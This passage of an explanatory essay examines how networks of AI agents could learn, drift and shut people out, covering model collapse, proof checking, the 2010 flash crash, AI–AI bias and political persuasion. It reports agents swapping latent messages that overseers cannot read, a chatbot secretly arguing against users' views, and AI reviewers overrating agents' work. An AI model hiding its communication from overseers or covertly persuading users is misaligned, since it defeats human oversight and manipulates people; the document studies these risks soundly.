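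With only a tiny share of real data, though, the estimate of the mean improves very slowly. It improves at the best possible rate as long as less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly as the generated share rises above half. By the estimates described earlier, AI's share of new web pages and articles is not far below half. The comparison is only a rough guide, because web pages aren't draws from a bell curve.

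A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) includes a more pessimistic result, that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows if as little as 0.1% of the data is synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer's result differs because their synthetic data improve along with the model that generates them, whereas the synthetic data in this analysis have a fixed flaw. The survey also reports criticism that many predictions of catastrophic collapse assume unrealistic training conditions.

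In a network, models learn from one another as well as from themselves. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw such a network as a graph with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A stable source, such as real data, never changes and has no incoming arrows. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives data from models with no path back to a stable source. In one of their examples, a model that learns only from itself collapses and causes a second model that learns from it to collapse too, even though the second model also receives data from a stable source. The other models in the graph are unaffected.

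This mathematics doesn't require the fresh data to come from people. "Real" data are data from the process that the model is meant to describe, so a thermometer can supply them for a weather model. A network therefore depends on people to the extent that they can observe processes that instruments can't.

### Filtering by a verifier

A network can also discard its worst output before its members learn from it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models whose output is checked by a verifier, which could be a person or a better model. Only the examples the verifier accepts go into the next round of training.

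In their linear model, filtering helps at first because it removes random errors. After many rounds, the model's estimate approaches the verifier's, so it reaches the truth if the verifier is right and ends up wrong by Δ if the verifier is wrong by Δ, however accurate it was at the start. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

An experiment with handwritten digits followed this pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real images. They then used a verifier trained on 60,000 real images to select the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit, and trained the generator on that selection. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The images deteriorated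 badly without a verifier, and with weak verifiers they stopped improving early or got worse.

The researchers also had a small language model summarise news stories for 15 rounds. They kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. The model improved and then levelled off with this filtering, but stayed near its starting score without it.

People took no part in the rounds, but the generator still learned from people indirectly, because the digit verifier had learned from human handwriting and the selection of summaries relied on existing reference texts. Human knowledge can evidently keep correcting a network after people stop contributing, but only on matters the verifier already covers.

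Another problem is that a verifier with narrow experience can reject good data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that use the little data they have to judge synthetic data. They reject good examples that look unfamiliar, so variety declines with each round. A hospital that had treated only adults, for instance, might discard realistic records of children.

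Networks of AI agents could easily have this problem if copies of one model both write and check the work. In the Remote Labor Index, AI reviewers greatly overrated some agents' work. A network that learned from verdicts like these would pick up the reviewers' mistakes.

### Drift without retraining

Text can also lose variety as it passes between models, even if they don't learn from it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrowed a design from research on human culture. Each language model rewrites a text and passes it to the next, and the researchers measure the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step. These properties tended to move towards particular levels, called attractors. The effect was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions gave the models more freedom.

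Small changes in each retelling can add up quickly. Suppose each retelling keeps 80% of the difference between a story's tone and a model's default tone. After ten retellings, only about 11% of the difference remains (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a gloomy story and a cheerful one would end up with nearly the same tone.

Telling agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may also hide drift by making the chain look artificially stable, according to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025). The paper tests this by sending 20 texts through chains of 15 agents, who are told to be as accurate as possible, simply to relay the message, or to be as inaccurate as possible. Each text is sent five times under each instruction, making 300 chains in all. The experiment uses GPT-3.5, so even a strong effect might not carry over to current models.

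Convergence is easier to see when models alternate between pictures and captions. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a prompt and another describe it. The first model then drew a new picture from that description, and the loop continued for 100 rounds. Across 700 runs with varied starting prompts, the pictures settled on about a dozen motifs, such as lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and city streets at night.

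This kind of drift in accuracy is easy to fix. Computers can copy a file exactly, so agents can pass on the original report along with their summaries, which people telling a story from memory can't do. The loss of variety is harder to prevent. A random prompt could disturb the picture loop, but nothing in the loop distinguishes a promising new style from a failure. Invention requires both departing from what is already known and finding out whether the result is any good.

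### Discoveries that a program can check

In games, a system can improve by learning from its own output. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than the best existing programs. But the rules determined who had won each game, and those results gave AlphaZero correct information that its moves alone did not contain.

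Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. A checker such as Lean reads proofs written in a formal language. A small program called the kernel tests each step, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier results or basic rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn from the few that pass.

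AI has used this method to settle a famous question about 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis for non-specialists.

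Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent grew like the square root of *n*, a problem with 400 variables would take about a million steps, compared with a 121-digit number of steps if the exponent were *n*. This example illustrates slower growth and is not the new algorithm's running time. The algorithm also solves the harder problem of counting how many choices of values satisfy all the conditions.

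An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, producing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and Lean has checked a version of the proof. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Mathematics thus gained an important result that people had not discovered and did not fully understand.

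Lean can't check whether a formal theorem says the same thing as the English sentence in a paper. Someone has to compare them, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models did this for the ETH proof. A person can repeat the comparison by reading only the definitions and the theorem, which is much less work than following the whole proof. Mathematicians could therefore keep control over what a network claims to have proved, even if they could no longer follow the proofs.

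"No human input" also describes only the search. People had posed the question in the 1990s, and most of the paper's 92 references are to human work. A network of AI mathematicians without people would inherit this work and could keep adding true theorems to it. Choosing theorems worth proving would be harder, because a proof checker accepts trivial and great results alike. The network could automate part of that judgement, for instance by favouring results that shorten many other proofs. This might miss ideas that become useful only a century later, but human mathematicians often miss those too.

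### Where checking takes a laboratory, a witness or a taster

In most sciences, AI can propose ideas faster than anyone can test them, so testing becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

Some tests can't be made much faster. A proof checker may take minutes, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years. An AI with better reasoning can choose more promising drugs and avoid useless trials, but it can't replace the patients. Patients are a source of medical knowledge even if they never read or write research.

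Robots can do much of the physical work in a chemistry laboratory. If a robot mixes two compounds and an instrument measures the result, the network gains new information without a person present. People would still have to build and repair the equipment until machines could do that too, but that would make them suppliers to the network rather than sources of information within it.

News is harder to automate because much of it happens where no instrument is recording. River gauges and satellites can detect a flood, but they can't detect that the mayor ignored a warning about it in a private meeting. That requires an account from someone who was there, and other witnesses or documents to check it against. A network without people could generate a plausible account from thousands of similar scandals, but it could not find out whether this mayor had ignored the warning.

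People's reports are themselves the evidence about taste, pain and preferences. An instrument can measure the salt in a bowl of noodles, and a model can predict from old reviews how much salt diners will like. The prediction stays accurate only if their tastes don't change, and somebody has to ask them to find out whether they have. Sensors that read facial expressions or brain activity would reduce the need for words, but the data would still come from people.

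### What could replace people, and how to find out

How well a network could manage without human sources depends on the type of knowledge:

| Knowledge | What can correct mistakes | Need for people as sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, games and some software | Proof checkers, rules and automatic tests | Small, mainly in choosing problems |
| Weather, traffic and the state of machines | Sensors | Small where the sensors are good |
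| Chemistry and biology | Experiments | Falling as laboratories become automated |
| Medicine | Trials and patients' records | High, since patients supply the data |
| Politics, crime and history | Witnesses, documents and recordings | High where nothing was recorded |
| Taste, pain and preferences | People's own reports | Unavoidable while the knowledge is about people |

Only part of software belongs in the row with mathematics, because a test can show that a booking program charges the right amount but not that customers find it easy to use. Most real tasks also span several rows. The decline in public writing on sites such as Stack Overflow therefore matters most where the lost contributions reported something new about the world, and less where a test could confirm the same answer.

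An experiment with historical data could show how well sensor data can replace human writing. Researchers could train four groups of identical models from scratch on text written before 2010. The first group would then learn only from its own output, and the second would also have proof checkers and software tests. The third would add sensor records from the next ten years, such as weather measurements, satellite images and laboratory readings. The fourth would receive everything the third did, plus what people wrote in those years. All four would keep their original data, so that the test measured the value of new information rather than the damage from discarding old information.

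The researchers would then ask each group about the world of 2020, including both rare and common facts. They would also have each group propose inventions, to compare with what people had produced by then. The first group would probably do badly on anything that had changed. The gap between the third and fourth groups would be more informative, because it would measure what human writing adds to what good instruments record. If that gap were small for crops, diseases and engineering but large for politics and fashion, a network could do without human reporters in the first three fields but not the other two.

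## Whether machine members would shut people out

A network that no longer needed people as sources could shut them out without banning them. It could become too fast for them to join, or too large and obscure for them to follow. Its machine members might ignore what people write, and its services might stop offering interfaces that people can use without an agent. Each problem has different remedies. People have the most experience with speed, because programs have traded with one another on financial markets for decades.

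### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dated 30 September 2010.

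The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 began when a fund manager made an ordinary decision to protect the fund against a fall in the shares it owned. The fund set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The order was worth $4.1 billion, according to the regulators' summary reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have managed the sale personally but used an algorithm. It fed orders to the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

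High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They try to hold very little at any moment, so they soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 pm, these firms traded about 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

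It also led the selling algorithm to sell more, because the algorithm used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. If fast traders added 10,000 contracts to a minute's volume by trading among themselves, the algorithm would sell another 900 in the next minute, even though no new buyer had arrived. By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same 13 minutes, all the sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings together sold about 80,000, while buyers who wanted to keep what they bought took only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

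At 2:45:28 a safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, buyers came back and the price began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. This is good evidence that the pause helped, though bargain hunters might have stopped the fall a little later anyway.

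*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's records of who traded, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. So the market could become unstable even with the machines behaving as usual, once a very large sell order met too few buyers willing to hold what they bought.

### What the pause did for people

No person could have followed those 14 seconds of trading, let alone stepped in. But a machine applied a rule that people had set beforehand for what should happen if prices moved too far too fast.

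The rule applied only on the exchange that had adopted it. While the E-Mini recovered, a second crisis spread through individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. People at the exchanges also corrected some of the damage afterwards by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those of a few minutes before.

Regulators extended the safeguards that year. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the first new rule made exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Moving price bands replaced that rule in 2013. A share can't trade outside its band, and if its price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for at least five minutes. A separate rule covers the whole American stock market. Trading normally stops for 15 minutes if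 the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020.

A trading pause helps only if people or their programs can use it to find out what is happening. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Pauses can also cause trouble, as on 24 August 2015, when the price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts and traders struggled to value funds that held some of the halted shares.

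Machines' speed shuts people out only where responding early gives an advantage. Someone who buys shares for retirement doesn't need to beat a program by a millisecond. Zhang and colleagues found that on Moltbook, half of the posts that drew a comment got the first one within 16 seconds, so a human member would rarely have been first. That would shut people out if the site hid later replies, but not if it ranked replies by quality. Designers can also remove the advantage of speed. A market could collect orders for a second and match them all at once, and a client could keep a job open for bids until the next day.

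### Twelve people reading without rest

Moltbook's agents wrote 483,065 posts and comments in the site's first nine days. At 20 seconds each, reading them all would take about 2,684 hours. To finish within the nine days would take about 12 people reading without rest, or 37 working eight hours a day. Twenty seconds is a reasonable guess for a comment of average length but too little for a long post. The site had only 149 agents on 30 January, two days into the period. If nearly all the writing came in the last seven days, keeping up would have taken about 16 people reading without rest.

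A company of Meta's size could easily hire 37 readers. People also take part in Reddit even though no one has read all of it. A network's volume becomes a barrier when people need to know what is happening across it, for instance because they are responsible for it.

People can learn a lot about a network by reading a random sample of its messages. If one message in a thousand contains a fraudulent offer, a reader who checks 3,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 20 seconds per message, that takes less than 17 hours, and it takes no longer on a network a hundred times as large. But a sample will almost certainly miss a single important message, such as one agent's instruction to another to empty a bank account. To find it, people would need software that searches every message, and they would depend on that software to select what they see.

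### Messages that people cannot read

Reading a sample of messages works only if they are in a language people understand. Agents that run on language models usually write to one another in ordinary words. This is slow because the sending model has to turn its internal state into text one token at a time, and the receiving model then has to process that text.

Since about 2023, researchers have tried latent communication, in which one agent passes its internal state directly to another. The agent can send hidden states, each of which is a long list of numbers that represents a token and that the model revises layer by layer. It can also send its KV cache, a working memory that stores some of the results so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares 18 ways of doing this and identifies capacity as the main attraction. A token chosen from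 a vocabulary of *V* can carry at most log₂*V* bits, which is about 17 bits if *V* is 100,000, while a single hidden state takes up more than 40,000 bits. The hidden state can include alternatives and their probabilities, most of which are lost when the model settles on a word.

A message can take up a lot of storage and carry little useful information, though. Results for latent messages so far are promising but mixed. Agents in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) needed 59.4% to 87.9% fewer tokens than agents that exchanged text. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2026) reports answers up to 24 times as fast, and describes itself as a feasibility study. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), latent exchanges between different Qwen3 models beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. However, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*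 (2026) cites a controlled study in which latent messages matched text but never did better.

Outsiders can't easily tell what such a message contributes. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by giving an agent working on one mathematics problem the message its partner had produced about a different problem. The smaller of two models scored 15 percentage points higher with the right message than with no message, and 8.3 points higher with the wrong one. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on what the message was about. Someone who saw only the better scores would have concluded that the agents were sharing ideas about the problem.

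If agents exchange words, an investigator can look for where a mistake entered the conversation. Latent messages can spread errors from agent to agent without leaving a written trace, as *LatentLens* (2026) warns. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) observes more generally that a shared language lets bystanders follow an exchange they aren't part of, and that agents take this away when they abandon it for greater bandwidth. One of its examples is a 2025 demonstration in which two agents on a phone call switched from speech to a stream of tones. Their developers had supplied the tones, and a free program could decode them, so that exchange was far easier to follow than one in latent messages.

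Agents have a reason to keep using words when they deal with unfamiliar agents. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* notes that deployed systems of agents still communicate in text because it is the only form that every model can use. Latent communication requires access to the internals of both models, and usually some work to align them. A hotel and an airline that use different suppliers' models would have to open them to each other, which neither has much reason to do. Liu expects text to remain the better choice between organisations and wherever people need to check the exchange. People would therefore probably first lose the ability to follow communication within a single company's team of agents. Outsiders could still read what those agents write to other companies, but couldn't see how the agents arrived at it.

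A company can also keep its systems communicating in text for its own reasons, such as finding faults, and others can press it to be open. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how far their systems can reason and communicate without words, and offers a measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model could do unseen. Customers and regulators still couldn't read the messages after disclosure, but they would at least know that.

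### A preference for AI prose

A person who is fast enough and writes clearly enough may still lose to a machine because another machine does the choosing. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) tested this with human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote new descriptions of the same items, and each model then chose between a human description and an AI one. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

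A preference for AI text would be reasonable if the text were better. The researchers therefore also asked people to choose, without telling them who wrote each text, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded people's.

| AI description | How often models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
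| Films, by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products and small or absent for films. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, and they were research assistants rather than shoppers. A sample that small is enough to make a difference of 53 percentage points convincing, but not a difference of 12. The models are also several generations old.

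Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models might be responding to a style rather than recognising an AI author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accepted that this was possible but considered it just as harmful, because a writing style is no evidence that the product is good. The result is the same for the person whose listing loses, but the remedies differ. A seller can imitate a style, but could do nothing about a model that somehow detected human authors and marked them down.

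Later work mostly supports the style explanation. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the original results from 21,828 choices and tested whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and an advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the finding bears on his business, but anyone can recalculate it from the public data.

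If the preference is for a style, what a judge is told about the author should also matter. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI judges preferred answers labelled as written by a person or an expert to answers labelled as written by AI. A machine may therefore favour AI prose when the source is unlabelled, but prefer text labelled as human when labels are present.

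### Replications in science and hiring

In peer review, leniency towards weak papers can look like a bias towards AI-assisted ones. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from leading AI conferences. At one of them, reviewers who had used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra favour towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when the researchers compared papers of similar quality. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

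Those reviewers were people with AI help. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review by AI systems alone, and the AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. Human annotators then checked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because these were the most extreme pairs, humans and AI reviewers probably disagreed less across all the papers.

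Hiring is closer to the original experiment, because applicants write letters to persuade a judge they never meet. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for the same 500 candidates and nine models scored them. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. In the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letter.

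Every letter in this experiment came from AI, so it can't show how people who write for themselves would fare. Pagan and colleagues cite a hiring simulation in which applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The disadvantage evidently varies with the task and with what else the judge can see, but in some settings it is large enough to change how people write.

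### How the preference would spread

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle at the same price, and their customers' AI agents choose between the two listings. If both owners write their own listings, each can expect half the sales. If one switches to AI, and the agents behave as the models did with GPT-4's product texts, she gets 89% of the sales. If her rival then switches too, each is back to half, and human writing has disappeared from the listings without anyone banning it. Neither owner can go back to writing their own without losing customers.

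Laurito and colleagues call the cost of keeping up a "gate tax". It can be small, since basic chatbots are cheap or free. But not every tool gives the same access. In the cover-letter experiment, every evaluator marked down letters from the two small models that an applicant could run on a laptop for free.

AI editing also harms writers by changing their meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models changed it substantially even when told to edit as little as possible, and made the texts both more emotional and more argumentative. A potter who admits that her glaze sometimes runs might find that the edited listing promises a unique finish. She still supplies the facts, but less of what the buyer reads is hers. If everyone's text becomes equally polished, readers also learn less from it. Pagan and colleagues cite research on Freelancer.com, which estimated that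 widespread AI use made written applications so uninformative that clients hired the most able workers 19% less often.

Buyers can't be relied on to correct the bias. If an agent picks a worse kettle, its owner may notice and replace the agent. But if both kettles are equally good, the buyer loses nothing when the agent favours one seller's prose, so only the other seller has a reason to complain. The simplest remedy is to give the agent better evidence, which a shopping agent could get by reducing each listing to the same facts, such as price, capacity and guarantee, before comparing them. The drop from 0.45 to 0.12 when evaluators could see the CV suggests that this would reduce the bias considerably but not eliminate it.

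### Services built for agents first

Most websites are still designed for a person looking at a screen. An agent can use them, but it has to find the right button and may fail when the layout changes. Companies have therefore begun to build interfaces for agents. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives a model a standard way to find out what a service can do and call its functions. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (2025) lets agents advertise their abilities and pass tasks to one another. Two payment protocols from September 2025, one from Google and one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, let an agent pay within limits its principal has approved. Some sites also publish plain-text versions of their pages for models to read.

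None of these shuts people out by itself. The danger would come later, from the cost of maintaining separate services for people and machines. Banks closed branches as more people banked online, and customers without a computer had to travel further. A travel company whose bookings came almost entirely from AI agents might likewise stop maintaining a website that people could use, leaving anyone without an agent unable to book.

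Machine members could also shut people out of science. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes proposals to replace the research paper with records made for agents, on the grounds that a paper leaves things out to suit a reader with limited time. A full record would be more useful to a machine, and people could ask a model for a summary. But if journals stopped publishing papers, people would need a capable model to learn about new results and would have to rely on its account of them.

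Developers have adopted these entrances faster than the public has. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 public servers for the Model Context Protocol. But there is no sign in Cloudflare's traffic data, which miss some agents, that most customers use these entrances. Until most do, a company that closed its entrance for people would lose most of its business.

Experiments with markets run by agents suggest that a badly designed market could disadvantage people even if they are free to join it. In November 2025, researchers at Microsoft published Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents bought meals and home repairs from businesses' agents. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply had 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better one. A restaurant owner who answered enquiries herself between courses would have sold almost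 nothing, however good her food. Agents could correct this by waiting for several offers and comparing them, but they didn't do so on their own, so someone has to notice the problem and build the wait into the market.

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office, and the model depended on people to run it. Staff ordered by chat and talked the model into discounts, people from a partner company restocked the shelves, and the shop lost money. Today's models are far more capable, but such a shop would still need people to buy the goods and stock the shelves.

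### How the barriers add up

A freelance translator could face all of these barriers at once. Suppose a client's agent posts a job at three in the morning through an interface that only agents can call. It receives 400 bids, closes the job after 60 seconds and has a model rank the bids by their cover notes. The translator is allowed to apply, but she is asleep, can't reach the interface and writes in her own style, which the model may rank lower. Removing one barrier wouldn't help her much. If the job stayed open all day, she would still need access to the interface, and if she had access, her bid would join 400 others that no person will read.

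The translator could overcome all four barriers with a bidding agent of her own. It could answer at night, read the other side's messages, write in the style that the ranking model scores highly and use the interface. So the barriers would first exclude people who have no agent, or only a poor one. With an agent, the translator would remain a supplier, but she would no longer speak for herself.

Excluding people who have agents would require a further change. Laurito and colleagues describe a speculative case in which the best models are available only to AI-run businesses and companies with models of their own. Those businesses might increasingly deal with one another because each prefers how the others write. This preference would add another cause to the argument from competition, in which automated companies choose automated partners for their speed. The agents might also bargain in latent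 messages, so the people they represented could see the final price but not how the agents reached it.

Clients own the agents that do the choosing, so they can prevent much of this if they want to. A client who wants a human translator can tell the agent to accept bids until evening and then read the best five himself. He will bother only if he thinks a person might do the job better or if he values dealing with one. Customers can also insist that companies keep services people can use directly, provided they can switch to a competitor. Threatening to switch has little effect if every airline closes its website to people in the same year.

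Legal authority works even where owners and customers don't care whether people are shut out, but regulators need a point where they can intervene and something they can measure. The CME could stop trading in the E-Mini because every trade ran through its computers, and a fall in price is easy to detect. Agents that deal directly with one another don't go through an exchange, but their payments still pass through banks and payment companies. A legislature could require those companies to delay unusual sums or demand a written record of what the agents agreed. It could also require essential services to keep a channel open to people, perhaps using personhood credentials to stop agents from crowding it.

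A regulator would find bias against human writing harder to detect than a falling price, because no single rejection reveals it. Researchers study discrimination by sending employers identical applications under different names, and the regulator could use a similar method. It could give shopping agents pairs of listings for the same product, one written by a person and one by AI, to measure how much each agent favours AI prose. It could then require the most biased agents to compare facts before style. It would need to repeat the test with each new model, since the ranking of evaluators in the cover-letter experiment changed completely when they were given a CV.

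## What people would lose, and whether a network without them could be worth having

People who lose their place in an information network may still benefit from it, like a diner whose AI agent chooses the restaurant. The loss is greater in public debate and government, because people use these to decide what counts as a benefit. The value of a network without people is disputed, since some thinkers would welcome a future in which AI takes over from humanity altogether.

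### Why debate needs people who can answer for what they say

Suppose an air regulator wants to phase out gas water heaters, and a resident writes that she can't afford a new one. Her letter is useful partly because officials know it comes from one resident and can write back to her. If they tell her about a subsidy, she may drop her objection, or she may explain that she rents her flat and the subsidy goes to landlords. She also has a reason to get things right, since she will either pay for a new heater or keep breathing fumes from the old ones.

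Debate doesn't require real names. Between 1769 and 1772, a writer who signed as Junius attacked the British government in a London newspaper, and historians still disagree about who it was. But readers could recognise one consistent voice and reply to it, and the government put the newspaper's printer on trial.

An AI agent can answer questions at least as well as most people who write to regulators, but it is much harder to make it bear consequences. It doesn't pay for heaters or get asthma, and whoever runs it can replace a discredited account within seconds. An agent that openly acts for a verified person avoids this problem, because others can hold that person responsible. If the account is undeclared, the other participants can't reach anyone behind it.

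### A thousand comments on a proposal

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on a proposal, 600 in favour and 400 against. If somebody adds 201 automated objections, the count becomes 600 to 601, and a majority appears to oppose the proposal. With 5,000 automated objections, visible support falls to 600 out of 6,000, or 10%, although no resident has changed their mind.

If *F* people are in favour, *A* are against and bots add *b* objections, the visible share in favour is *F* / (*F* + *A* + *b*). The majority reverses once *b* exceeds *F* − *A*. The number of fakes needed therefore depends on the margin, not on how many people take part. Only 201 fakes would reverse a majority of 500,100 to 499,900 among a million real comments.

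The 400 real opponents lose too, because officials who discover the fakes may discount every objection, including the one from the resident who rents her flat.

A dispute of this kind arose in Southern California in 2025, when the regional air district received more than 20,000 comments opposing new rules it was considering on gas appliances. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI tools for political campaigns. When staff tried to verify a small sample, several people said they had never written or authorised the messages sent in their names, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). CiviClick denies sending anything without consent. Government Technology reports that, according to the company's chief executive, the campaign contacted more than half a million people. A 4% response rate would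 account for the number of comments.

Only five people replied, and three of them knew nothing about their comments. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The board rejected the rules, but a gas company, estate agents and chambers of commerce had also opposed them, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

Automation can distort a count of objections even when every objector is real. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to housing and then sends it to every project under review. The objector is sincere but hasn't looked at the plans. Officials could learn more by surveying residents picked at random. A sample of 400 would estimate support to within about five percentage points, and automated messages couldn't change the result.

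### How well AI persuades

AI can be very persuasive when people agree to talk to it about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved their ratings by an average of 11.8 points compared with a control group. This average doesn't measure how many people changed sides. In a follow-up with an earlier version of the model, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

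The models were most persuasive when instructed to provide facts and evidence. Access to personal details about the listener added less than one point. This is partly reassuring, since people in a debate ought to respond to evidence. But the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had these conversations were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The effect was concentrated among people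 who already supported the cause.

A campaign could therefore distort a public consultation without using fake commenters. Suppose 10,000 residents are evenly divided on a proposal, and 5% of each side would normally comment. If AI raised the commenting rate by 12.8 percentage points on one side only, that side would submit 890 comments and the other 250. Every comment would express a real resident's sincere opinion, but officials would see 78% support for a view that half the residents hold.

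Both sets of experiments paid people to take part, which guaranteed the models an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

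Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

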